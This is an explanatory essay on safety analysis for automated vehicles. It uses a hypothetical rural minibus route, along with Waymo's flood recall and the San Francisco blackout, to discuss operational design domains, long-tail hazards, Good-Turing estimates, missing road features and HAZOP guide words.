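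If the analysts look only at what the table allows, they will find no hazards involving cattle. Once they add "livestock" to the dynamic elements, they will almost certainly identify the risk of hitting a cow, and they may also notice that hard braking could throw passengers from their seats. A herd could surround the minibus for 20 minutes, and if the field is next to the railway, the back of the minibus could be over the rails.

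"Marked" is harder to define because paint fades gradually. ISO's draft requires an objective measurement for every attribute, but the table gives none for markings. If the farm road is 2 kilometres long and has lost its centre line for 100 metres around a bend, the line is still visible on 95% of the road. The road would pass a rule that requires 90% but fail one that allows no gap longer than 20 metres.

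Under the 90% rule, the bare bend is inside the ODD, so the analysts have to ask how the minibus will keep to its side when a tractor comes the other way. Under the 20-metre rule, the bend is outside the ODD, so they have to ask what the minibus will do when it gets there. If they measure nothing, they may assume from the map that the line exists and ask neither question.

The taxonomy classes the level crossing as part of the road. ISO's draft counts anything with a fixed location as scenery, even if its state changes, and gives the example of a bridge that opens for ships. The crossing's barriers and warning lights are therefore scenery too. Trains are dynamic elements, but the table does not list them. An analyst working from the table would think of hitting a barrier, missing a red light or skidding on wet rails, but would see stopping on the crossing as no worse than stopping anywhere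 else on the road.

Adding trains to the table reveals the worst hazard on the route, but not why the minibus might stop on the crossing. The table already allows ordinary motor vehicles, and a queue of them on the far side becomes dangerous only when the minibus follows it onto the rails. An analyst would find this by writing the scenario, so the crossing is a good argument for York's three descriptions.

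### Whether a narrow ODD defines the danger away

The operator could respond by narrowing the ODD further to explicitly exclude livestock and any gap in the markings. Under Hawkins's guidance, such limits may be necessary if a developer cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions.

The main argument for a narrow ODD is that people can test it. If a team tries five values for each attribute, eight attributes produce 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, while six produce 15,625. With two fewer attributes, the same number of tests covers 25 times the share of combinations. HORIBA MIRA argues that the bounds must be narrow enough to keep testing practicable, because wider ones require either more tests or a sparser sample that misses more flaws. Another argument is that a narrow ODD lets a company claim only what it can prove. Adding "livestock" to a minibus's ODD without testing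 it around livestock would make the minibus no safer and would mislead its passengers.

The objection is that excluding a cow from a document does not remove it from the road. Assume that the minibus injures someone on one trip in a million when it is within its ODD. As before, it meets a loose cow on one trip in 2,000, and one encounter in ten injures somebody. The probability of an injury on any given trip is then

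0.9995 × 0.000001 + 0.0005 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000051,

or 51 in a million. The operator could truthfully advertise one injury per million trips within the ODD, but about 98% of the injuries would happen outside it.

Excluding a condition makes people safer if somebody can keep the vehicle away from it. The operator can cancel the service when snow is forecast, so excluding snow prevents accidents. Excluding cattle would do the same if the farmer put up a fence and a self-closing gate. Without them, the exclusion changes only the safety claim, because the minibus has no other way out of the village and could still meet cattle.

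Much of the dispute is about whether the ODD should also limit what the safety analysts study. Osborne and Hawkins cite a 2020 paper in which Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe the main purpose of an ODD as confining the safety analysis to what is necessary. Osborne and Hawkins argue the reverse, that the description need only be as detailed as the analysis requires, but the analysis itself "must always be complete, correct, and defensible".

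Nobody could meet that standard on a public road if it were taken literally. In *Defining operating scenarios*, Hawkins asks only for scenarios that are unexpected but predictable, including unexpected objects. A cow on a road between two cattle fields is predictable. A reasonable compromise would let the operator exclude cattle from the conditions in which the minibus may operate normally, but still require the analysts to work out what happens when a cow appears. ISO's draft is consistent with this, since it calls for tests of how a system responds outside its ODD.

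HORIBA MIRA's proposals would make it harder to hide a convenient exclusion. The manufacturer would submit a safety case for the vehicle, and the operator would submit another for the deployment, including any hazards specific to the route. A regulator could compare the two and see, for example, that the vehicle's ODD excludes livestock while the route passes a cattle farm. But the comparison depends on the quality of the route survey, and a surveyor who drives the farm road in January, when the cattle are indoors, may record no livestock.

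## Unexpected hazards: animals, debris, floods and what nobody listed

A surveyor who missed the cattle in January could return in June and add them to the route description. A return visit works for dangers the surveyor would recognise, but others take a form the designers did not foresee or fit no listed category.

A cow on the farm road is a familiar hazard. Engineers know how big cows are and can test the minibus around them, but they can't know when one will be on the road. The minibus therefore has to approach every blind bend slowly enough to stop if there is a cow around it.

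The kangaroo was an unfamiliar form of a familiar hazard, because Volvo's engineers had designed for large animals but had moose in mind. A truck under tow may be another example, since trucks are among the most common things on a road. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after two of its robotaxis hit one in Phoenix.

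Some hazards fit no listed category. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to give way to fighter jets.

Companies often call such situations "edge cases", which suggests that they are rare. Koopman argues that for software trained on data, rarity in the training data is what matters. Software trained on dry and rainy days may have no good basis for handling a damp road. Familiar things can also combine in unfamiliar ways, such as a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it. Many actual mishaps involve even more ordinary situations. Tech Brew (2026) cites Waymo's trouble with school buses as too common a situation to be an edge case, though it would count under Koopman's definition if the software's training data had too few school buses.

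### Known and unknown scenarios

Under ISO 21448, the cow and the kangaroo's hop are possible triggering conditions, which are dangerous only to a design with a matching weakness. For example, low sun over the farm road could dazzle a camera and hide a cow but would not affect a radar.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a scheme that sorts triggering conditions into five groups: weather and light, the road and the objects around it, communication and other interference, other road actors, and the vehicle's own behaviour. A cow in low sun on a bend involves three of these groups. Burton and McDermid consider complex interactions between the environment and the system difficult or even impossible to predict, whereas a single cause such as glare is fairly obvious. Developers also need to know how often each condition occurs, which can require statistics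 that nobody has collected. For example, a highway authority probably doesn't record how often cows are on a farm road, even if it counts the lorries.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an oncoming tractor that the minibus can pass safely | Area 2: a cow in low sun, which the engineers know the camera can miss |
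| Unknown | Area 4: a hot-air balloon landing in the next field, which nobody thought of but which does not affect the minibus | Area 3: a kangaroo's hop, before Volvo's engineers knew that it confused the cars |

The example in Area 3 is possible only in hindsight, since nobody can list what they do not know.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing failures in automated driving, explains that the search for hazardous scenarios continues after release, and that any new ones go back through the same assessment and redesign.

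Testing is meant to shrink Area 3, but finding a hazard does not remove it. When the team discovers that the minibus misses cows in low sun, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and it moves to Area 1 only when a better sensor or a lower speed has solved the problem. Scenarios can also move back. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update or change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience.

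Before release, developers have to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", a requirement quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024). They can look for such scenarios by varying the details of a scene systematically or at random, but a simulator varies only what a person chose to vary. If that is a cow's position, speed and colour, the simulator will never make the cow hop. Koopman (2018) noted in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that simulation and closed test tracks test only what somebody has thought of. Testing on public roads does not have this limitation, but it can take a very long time.

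### Why the last hazards take so long to find

The time needed to find unexpected hazards through testing depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman's 2018 example assumes that a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each occurs once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing then reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The same billion miles reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

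The earlier example of 10,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once in 10 million miles, is less extreme. A vehicle meets one of these hazards about every 1,000 miles. After a million miles, the team had seen fewer than a tenth of the kinds. After 10 million miles, the chance that any given kind has not appeared is e^(−1), or about 37%, which leaves about 3,700 kinds unseen. Even if the engineers have fixed all the others, the vehicle will meet an unfixed hazard about every 2,700 miles. To reduce the rate to one per million miles, they could leave only ten kinds unfixed, which would take about 69 million miles of testing.

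With just ten common kinds at the same total rate, the team would see each of them about 1,000 times in 10 million miles.

These figures assume that every fix works. Koopman doubts this is realistic, citing a Wired report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If one fix in five failed, the vehicle would meet an unfixed hazard about every 2,000 miles.

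*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios before release might cost more than any company could afford. Koopman now thinks catching enough edge cases will easily take another decade, if it is possible at all.

It is still uncertain how heavy the tail is, and Koopman's own 2018 slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The number of "kinds" of hazard also depends partly on the software. If a vehicle that has learned to brake for cows also brakes for horses, donkeys and llamas, those four animals count as one kind of hazard. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries suggests that on its usual streets, the surprises its cars cannot handle are either fairly rare or seldom cause serious harm.

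### Estimating what is still unseen

A team cannot count the hazards it has not met, but it can estimate how often it will meet them. The method, called the Good-Turing estimate, comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. If *n* is the number of encounters so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about

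*f*₁ / *n*.

This is because any of the *n* encounters could have come last. That encounter would have been a surprise only if no other was of the same kind, which is true of exactly *f*₁ of them.

In the example with 10,000 kinds, 10 million miles produce about 10,000 encounters, and about 3,700 kinds appear exactly once. Dividing 3,700 by 10,000 gives an estimate of 37%, which matches the share of future encounters that will involve unseen kinds. With ten common kinds, none appears only once, so the estimate is zero.

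Most miles contain no hazard. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) gives a version of the Good-Turing estimator for such cases, which divides the number of items of interest seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a minibus has met 12 kinds of hazard exactly once in 600,000 miles, it can expect to meet a new kind about every 50,000 miles.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the method to situations that a system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. They tested it on movement data from wearable sensors and on records of 275 hospital admissions. In both, situations with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95% of what the system would encounter. They did not test it on vehicles, and the estimate depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the situations. It rose when they split 14 activities into 78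 combinations of activity, sensor angle and intensity. A team that logs "cow" will get a lower estimate than one that logs "brown cow, lying down, at dusk".

The estimate also assumes that future miles will resemble the test miles and that somebody records every encounter. A summer of testing gives no information about snow, and a hazard the minibus fails to detect may never enter the log. The basic formula doesn't account for severity, although Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each situation by its risk. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which a sample of a million tickets probably won't include even though they are arguably the most important outcome in the lottery.

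### Listing more objects, or defining hazards by their effects

One remedy is to give engineers and their software a longer list of hazards. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted the things that can cause trouble for an automated vehicle into 15 classes. They started with 588 crash records, but these clustered around a few causes, so they added cases from the news and their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody can classify an unknown element before identifying it. They tested the list on 117 further crash reports from California, where most of the original records also came from, so the test could reveal little about hazards that had not yet caused crashes there.

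Datasets also contain few examples of some rare objects. SearchAD, a 2026 dataset with 90 rare categories, has labels for about 125,000 traffic cones but only 32 firefighters, 14 donkeys and 6 medical personnel, according to Voxel51's company blog post *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*. Such small counts limit how precisely anyone could measure an error rate. If a detector found all 14 donkeys, its true miss rate for donkeys could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

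The alternative is to define a hazard by its effect, for example as "anything solid in the path". The minibus would then brake for a donkey without having to recognise it, and thousands of kinds of object would need only one response. The rule works well for cows, fallen branches and sofas, but less well for harmless solid objects and for dangers that aren't solid.

| In the path | What the rule "brake for anything solid" does | What the minibus should do |
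|---|---|---|
| Steam from a drain | Nothing, unless the sensors mistake the steam for an object | Slow down, because the steam may hide somebody |
| Empty plastic bag | Brakes needlessly | Continue |
| Barrier tape | Brakes if the sensors detect something so thin | Stop, because the tape marks a closed area |
| Floodwater | Nothing, because water is not solid | Stop, unless the water is clearly shallow |

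Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that dragged emergency barrier tape and downed power lines along the street. Both are dangerous for reasons other than impact. Tape is too light to damage a minibus, but it matters because it marks off an area where, for example, firefighters may be working. A downed power line can look much like tape, but it may electrocute a passenger who steps out.

A better rule would have the minibus avoid anything that could block it, take away its grip, carry a dangerous current or mark a closed area. This is still a list, but a list of effects is much shorter than a list of objects and less likely to have gaps. But some effects are impossible to judge without recognising the object. A remote assistant might tell tape from a cable through the cameras, but only if the vehicle contacts them, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident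 in situations they have not learned to handle.

Braking for harmless things can also be dangerous, since it can throw passengers from their seats or cause a rear-end collision. If hitting a dangerous object would be 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the minibus should brake whenever the chance that the object is dangerous is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. On a quiet farm road, that means braking for nearly every bag. On the level crossing, where a needless stop might be as bad as hitting the object, the threshold rises to 50%. A 2021 draft of ISO 21448 includes an example of how to set and validate an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking.

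### Floods, debris and a cat

Floodwater is a well-known hazard, but a 2026 incident showed that detecting it is not enough. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). According to a letter from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, reported in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software could recognise the hazard and slow down, but still let the car enter standing water on faster roads.

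In ISO 21448's terms, this looks more like a gap in the specification than a limit of the sensors. SFist guessed that Waymo had overcompensated for earlier cars that stopped in traffic for small puddles. Its only evidence was a video, but developers do face a trade-off between blocking traffic by stopping for every puddle and eventually driving into deep water by only slowing down.

Whether the car should stop or continue depends on the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. A precise elevation map of the road could help, because still water lies level. Where the road is 60 centimetres lower than it is at the water's edge, the water is 60 centimetres deep.

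As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated the cars' maps. All the affected vehicles had the update by the day of the incident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. That was fast, but weather restrictions keep cars away from floods without improving how they respond to one. Waymo was still developing the full remedy in May.

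Restrictions also depend on the forecast and on getting every car off the road in time. Waymo had already reduced its fleet when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, and it paused service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another became disabled elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

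The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, and that one of its cars killed a neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. The ISO standards count only harm to people, so a developer who follows them alone could include the cat's death in the safety analysis only by treating it as a warning about the risk to small children.

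### What a cow might do next

A cow beside the road is harder to deal with than one standing in it, because the minibus has to predict whether she will move. Driving software often relies on assumptions about how others will behave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into formulas for safe distances. For example, it calculates a safe following distance by assuming that the car ahead will not brake harder than a stated limit. The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, sets out the kinds of assumption a safety model should include, such as how fast other road users may accelerate or change direction.

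These limits work because most road users know the rules and want to avoid a crash. *The Rare Events That Teach Driving Models* (2026), from the mapping company Bee Maps, points out that an animal entering the road does not follow traffic rules. Its next movement is therefore hard to predict from those rules.

The choice of limit makes a large difference. Suppose the minibus is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, and a cow is standing 2 metres to the side of its path. If the minibus takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres a second every second, it needs about 22 metres to stop. At a walk of 1 metre a second, the cow takes 2 seconds to reach the path, in which time the minibus could travel 27 metres. Ignoring the vehicle's length, the minibus can always either stop short of the cow or pass before she arrives.

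A startled cow moving at 5 metres a second can reach the minibus's path in 0.4 seconds. If she starts when the minibus is between about 5 and 22 metres away, it can neither stop nor get past in time. Slowing down does not fully solve the problem, because 0.4 seconds is less than the reaction time, so no passing speed guarantees that the minibus will avoid her. It would have to wait or leave more room. With a gap of 4 metres, it could pass at up to 8 mph.

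The minibus can pass at 30 mph if its software assumes that a cow moves at no more than 1 metre a second, but it must stop for any cow near the verge if the assumed limit is 5. With cattle along an unfenced road, it might then never reach the motorway. A human driver faces the same uncertainty and usually slows down, watches the animal and accepts a small risk. Software could do the same, but its developers would be choosing how much risk to accept rather than proving that a collision is impossible.

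Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also determines who is to blame when somebody breaks a rule, but a cow cannot give way or be at fault.

Developers can set different limits for animals, but the software then has to identify them. If an object is already in the path, detecting that it is solid is enough to justify braking. If the object is on the verge, the software also has to classify it, because a cow might walk into the road and a parked trailer of the same size would not. A sensible design would judge objects in the path by their effects, use classes to predict what might enter the path, and treat anything it could not identify as something that might move.

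### Finding hazards after release

Because some hazards will remain undiscovered at release, UL 4600 includes safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. The minibus's safety case might claim that the vehicle detects large animals at least 40 metres away in daylight, with at most one late detection in 1,000 encounters. If the records show five late detections in 1,000 encounters, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer then has to find the cause, correct the vehicle or restrict where it runs, and revise the safety case.

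Indicators can also track how often the minibus meets new kinds of hazard. The operator could log every object the minibus failed to identify and count the kinds that have appeared only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, a rise in that count per mile would suggest that the minibus was meeting more unfamiliar hazards than the safety case allowed for, perhaps because the service had moved to a new area.

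*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) outlines how a company could use this kind of monitoring in its safety argument. The company would search aggressively for unusual situations and respond to near misses before a similar event caused a loss. The argument fails if many vehicles meet the same unfamiliar hazard at once, as when a flash flood reaches every robotaxi in a district before anyone has analysed the first report.

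Responding to near misses matters because most encounters with a hazard do no harm. Suppose one encounter in 100 injures somebody. If the company could fix each of the 3,700 kinds of hazard still unseen after 10 million test miles immediately after first meeting it, those first encounters would injure about 37 people. Waiting for an injury before each fix would raise that number to about 3,700.

A real fix takes time, and a larger fleet has more encounters in the meantime. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 200 miles a day covers 10 million miles in 50 days. If each fix takes 50 days, the fleet will meet each hazard about once more before the fix arrives, and the total rises to 74 injuries. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles would meet each hazard about ten more times, and the total would be about 400 injuries. A company that expands its fleet tenfold without speeding up its fixes could therefore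 injure more than five times as many people while finding the same hazards.

Human drivers and machines will inevitably discover some hazards only on the job. Machines have an advantage because one vehicle's mistake can lead to a correction in all of them, as Waymo's same-day update showed. But the people injured when a machine first meets a hazard may include pedestrians and farmers who never agreed to take part. Koopman accepts that collecting data and fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough in the early stages, but argues that aviation would never have become so safe if engineers had waited for planes to crash first.

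A company can reasonably discover a hazard after release if a careful search would have missed it, and if the company limits the damage a surprise can do and acts on near misses. Late discovery is much harder to justify for floods in Texas or cattle on a farm road, which any local driver could have named before the first trip.

The minibus operator has a safer way to find some of the remaining hazards, because a human driver stays at the wheel for the first year. Each time she brakes for something the software ignored, the operator learns of a hazard without anyone being hurt. But at 200 miles a day, the minibus would cover only 73,000 miles that year. It would meet fewer than 1% of the hazards that occur once in 10 million miles while she was there, and the others after she had left.

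## Missing expected features: worn lane markings, dark traffic lights and lost signals

A record of the driver's braking does not reliably show which features are missing from the road. Where the centre line has worn away on the farm road, she steers by the verges and may never brake, so the log shows an uneventful trip. The operator would have to compare the features the software detected with those that should have been there to find out that the line was missing.

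The software has a similar difficulty, since its line detector can return an empty result either because the road has no line or because it missed a good one. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) explains why the rest of the software cannot tell which has happened. The sensors and the programs that interpret them build a "world model", a constantly updated description of the surroundings. The software that chooses the vehicle's path has to treat this model as true because it has nothing to check the model against. If the model is wrong, a decision that correctly follows from it can steer the minibus into a ditch.

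### What "no line" means

Suppose 99% of a road has lane lines, and a detector finds 98% of them but reports a false line on 1% of the unmarked road. If we divide the road into 10,000 equal stretches, 9,900 have a line and 100 do not. The detector misses the line on 198 stretches and correctly reports no line on 99. The line is therefore absent in 99 of its 297 reports of "no line", or one in three.

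On a second road, 20% is unmarked and the detector is the same. It misses 160 of the 8,000 lines and correctly reports no line on 1,980 of the 2,000 bare stretches. The line is now truly absent in 1,980 cases out of 2,140, or 93%. In general, if *u* is the unmarked share of the road, *m* the share of lines the detector misses and *f* its rate of false lines, the probability that a line is absent when the detector reports none is

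*u*(1 − *f*) / [*u*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *u*)*m*].

In both cases the minibus cannot detect where its side of the road ends, so it should slow down and steer by other cues, but the two roads need different repairs. If the operator sent a paint crew to every "no line" report on the first road, the crew would find good paint two times out of three. A perfect detector would cut the reports there from 297 to 100, but on the second road only from 2,140 to 2,000, so money for the second road would be better spent on paint.

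When the detector is at fault, the repair depends on why it missed the line. Molloy and McDermid list three sources of uncertainty in software trained on data. The software may make some errors even on clear images, which calls for better training. The image may be poor, perhaps because of a dirty lens. Or the software may be in use on roads it was not meant for, and then cleaning the lens or repainting the line will not help.

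Wet weather also makes a report of "no line" less reliable. Road paint contains tiny glass beads that reflect headlight beams back towards the vehicle, and a film of water over the beads dims the line at night. The detector might then miss 20% of lines instead of 2%, for example.

| Chance that the line is truly absent when the detector reports none | Road 1% unmarked | Road 20% unmarked |
|---|---|---|
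| Dry day, detector misses 2% of lines | 33% | 93% |
| Wet night, detector misses 20% of lines | 5% | 55% |

On a wet night on the well-marked road, 19 out of 20 such reports would be about paint that is still there. If an operator used those trips to compile a list of worn markings, most of the entries would be places where puddles hid the paint.

A second look helps if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If another vehicle with the same error rates passes on another day and also reports no line, the chance that the line is absent on the first road rises from 33% to 96%, provided the two vehicles' errors are independent. A second image from the same camera a moment later helps far less, because the same glare or dirt is probably still there. Molloy and McDermid point out that cameras now rarely fail completely, but makers have less control over intermittent failures,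 and some electrical faults are hard for software to detect while the vehicle is driving.

The rarest error in the example is also the most dangerous, because the minibus has no reason to slow down when the detector reports a line that doesn't exist. This happens on 1 in 10,000 stretches on the first road and 20 in 10,000 on the second. Molloy and McDermid show an image in which a system for guiding aircraft along taxiways picked out the joins in the concrete as well as the painted yellow lines. A seam of tar on the farm road could have the same effect. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces missed lines but increases false ones. If it missed only 1% of lines but reported false ones on 5% of bare stretches, the second road would have 80 misses instead of 160, but 100 false lines instead of 20.

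### Kinds of missing feature

A vehicle can rely on features besides lane markings. The table sorts the ways an expected feature can be missing and gives the assumption that fails in each case.

| What is wrong | What the designers had assumed | What the vehicle can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Absent: a lane that never had a centre line | Every two-way road has one | Verges, road width, oncoming traffic |
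| Worn: 100 metres of line gone on a bend | Paint lasts between surveys | The line before and after the gap, a map of where it ran |
| Hidden: snow over the markings | Whatever is on the road is visible | Marker posts, tyre tracks, satellite position |
| Switched off: a traffic light without power | A signal always shows a colour | The unlit signal itself, the map, the movement of other traffic |
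| Contradicted: old and new lines at roadworks | Only one set of lines is visible | Cones, temporary signs, the path of other vehicles |
| Out of date on the map: a junction rebuilt as a roundabout | The road has not changed since the survey | Cameras, radar, road signs |
| No satellite position: a deep cutting or tunnel | The vehicle can always find itself on the map | Wheel rotation, motion sensors, landmarks |
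| No data link: a failed mobile network | A remote assistant can always reply | On-board sensors and rules set in advance |

The cues in the last column are not always independent. Heavy snow covers the kerb as well as the paint, and a power cut can disable traffic lights and phone masts together. Some cues also become unreliable quickly. Suppose the minibus loses both the lane markings and its satellite position, and the heading from its motion sensors is off by half a degree. It will drift sideways by almost 0.9 metres in every 100. If it is 2.2 metres wide and the lane is 3.5 metres wide, it has 0.65 metres to spare on each side. It will use that up in about 75 metres, or less than six seconds at 30 mph.

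Contradicted features are hard to handle because the detector may be working perfectly. At roadworks, it can correctly find the old white line where the map shows it, but following that line leads into the works. Wrong data can also be worse than missing data, because a vehicle can respond to losing its position but may carry on if its position is false. HORIBA MIRA recommends that any vehicle using wireless data be required to stay safe when the data is lost or corrupted. It also advises caution about letting remote inputs control a vehicle's motion directly.

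A failed light can be easy or nearly impossible to recognise, depending on whether it is ever dark in normal operation. A working traffic light always shows a colour, so a dark one is visibly broken. But the warning lights at the minibus's level crossing are dark whenever no train is coming. If they fail, the crossing looks clear, unless the railway has designed the barriers to come down when the power fails.

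### Asking "no", "less" and "other than"

Engineers can look for such assumptions before anyone drives the route. One method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s for process plants. A team considers what each part of a system should deliver and combines that with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "more flow" through a valve, the team asks what would happen if too much liquid came through. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) says the method has succeeded mainly because it is simple and teams can use it at the very start of development.

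*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that the standard guide words include none for the specific tasks of automated driving. Molloy and McDermid therefore reinterpret the words for perception. "No" becomes a failure to identify something relevant in the scene, and "other than" becomes a wrong classification, as when a Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light. They add "intermittent" and drop "before" and "after", because the content of the world model matters, not the order in which it was filled.

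Applied to the centre line on the farm road, a few of these words go a long way.

| Guide word | What the detector does | Assumption it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No | Reports no line on the bend | The paint exists and the camera can see it |
| Less | Finds the line for only 10 metres ahead | Enough line is visible to plan the bend |
| As well as | Reports a tar seam as a second line | Only paint looks like paint |
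| Other than | Takes the line at the road's edge for the centre line | Each line's position shows what it means |
| Intermittent | Finds the line in some images and loses it in others | A line once found stays found |

"Less" implies a speed limit. With the same brakes and reaction time as in the cow example, the minibus needs about 22 metres to stop from 30 mph. If it can see faint paint only 10 metres ahead and has no other cue, it must drive no faster than about 18 mph to stop within that distance.

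Intermittent detection can be dangerous if the software discards its earlier observations. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid recount that the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded the record of her movement each time. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. A lane-keeping system with the same flaw would lose its record of a line's course whenever it intermittently failed to detect worn paint.

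The same questions apply to messages. *SaSeVAL* (2021), a paper on validating safety and security together, applies "no" to a wireless warning of roadworks ahead. The automated car relies on this warning to return control to its driver, who is not expected to be watching the road. Without it, the car may drive into the roadworks and kill somebody. The paper assigns this event the second-strictest of ISO 26262's four safety levels and sets the goal that control must return to the human whenever the warning fails. The minibus has no human to take control, so its designers would need another way to detect the roadworks.

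*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that a HAZOP's results suffer when the team draws the study's boundary badly, and that the number of combinations can grow very quickly. Applying ten guide words to 30 inputs gives 300 questions, and covering every pair of simultaneous deviations would take more than 40,000, so teams tend to consider one deviation at a time. They also cannot ask about an input that nobody listed, such as how quickly remote assistants answer.

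### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of intersections.

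Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where each vehicle halts and waits its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes waited for a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked how many cars had stopped. Waymo at first refused to say, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported in a filing that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned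 that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It said requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and that it suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car was in the way of firefighters arriving at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

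These accounts only partly agree. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four. The substation incident happened shortly after 2.18 p.m., well before the surge Waymo described, though nothing in the record links it to a dark signal. The city concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Its staff also had more urgent work than writing reports, so 42 is probably an undercount.

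A small increase in how often cars request help can produce a long queue. Suppose 800 cars each meet six dark signals an hour and request help at 5% of them, making 240 requests an hour. If each request takes a minute, five assistants can handle 300 an hour, and waits are short. If the cars request help at 10% of signals, there are 480 requests, and after an hour 180 cars are waiting. The next car to request help would wait 36 minutes. In practice the queue would grow more slowly because waiting cars don't reach more signals, but they would be blocking the road.

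The team would have raised the problem by applying the guide word "late" to the assistant's answer. It would also have had to consider hundreds of late answers together. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Marking a blackout makes sense because finding no light, like finding no lane line, means different things in different conditions. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day and the software misses one lit signal in 1,000. When it finds no light, the signal is dark only about half the time, so asking for confirmation is reasonable. If a third of the signals are known to be dark, that chance rises to 99.8%, and the car can treat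 the junction as a four-way stop without asking. A failed phone network could keep the blackout message from reaching the car, but a car that had just passed three dark signals could draw the same conclusion by itself.

New California rules will also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to clear their vehicles from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

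### Roadworks

Roadworks combine several kinds of missing feature. Lanes on the map no longer exist, old lines contradict new ones, and the road surface may be gone. Koopman and Widen mention a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Fresh concrete is flat, grey and roughly where the road should be, so obstacle detection could easily miss the problem. The missing feature was a surface that could bear the car's weight, which designers would be unlikely to list as expected.

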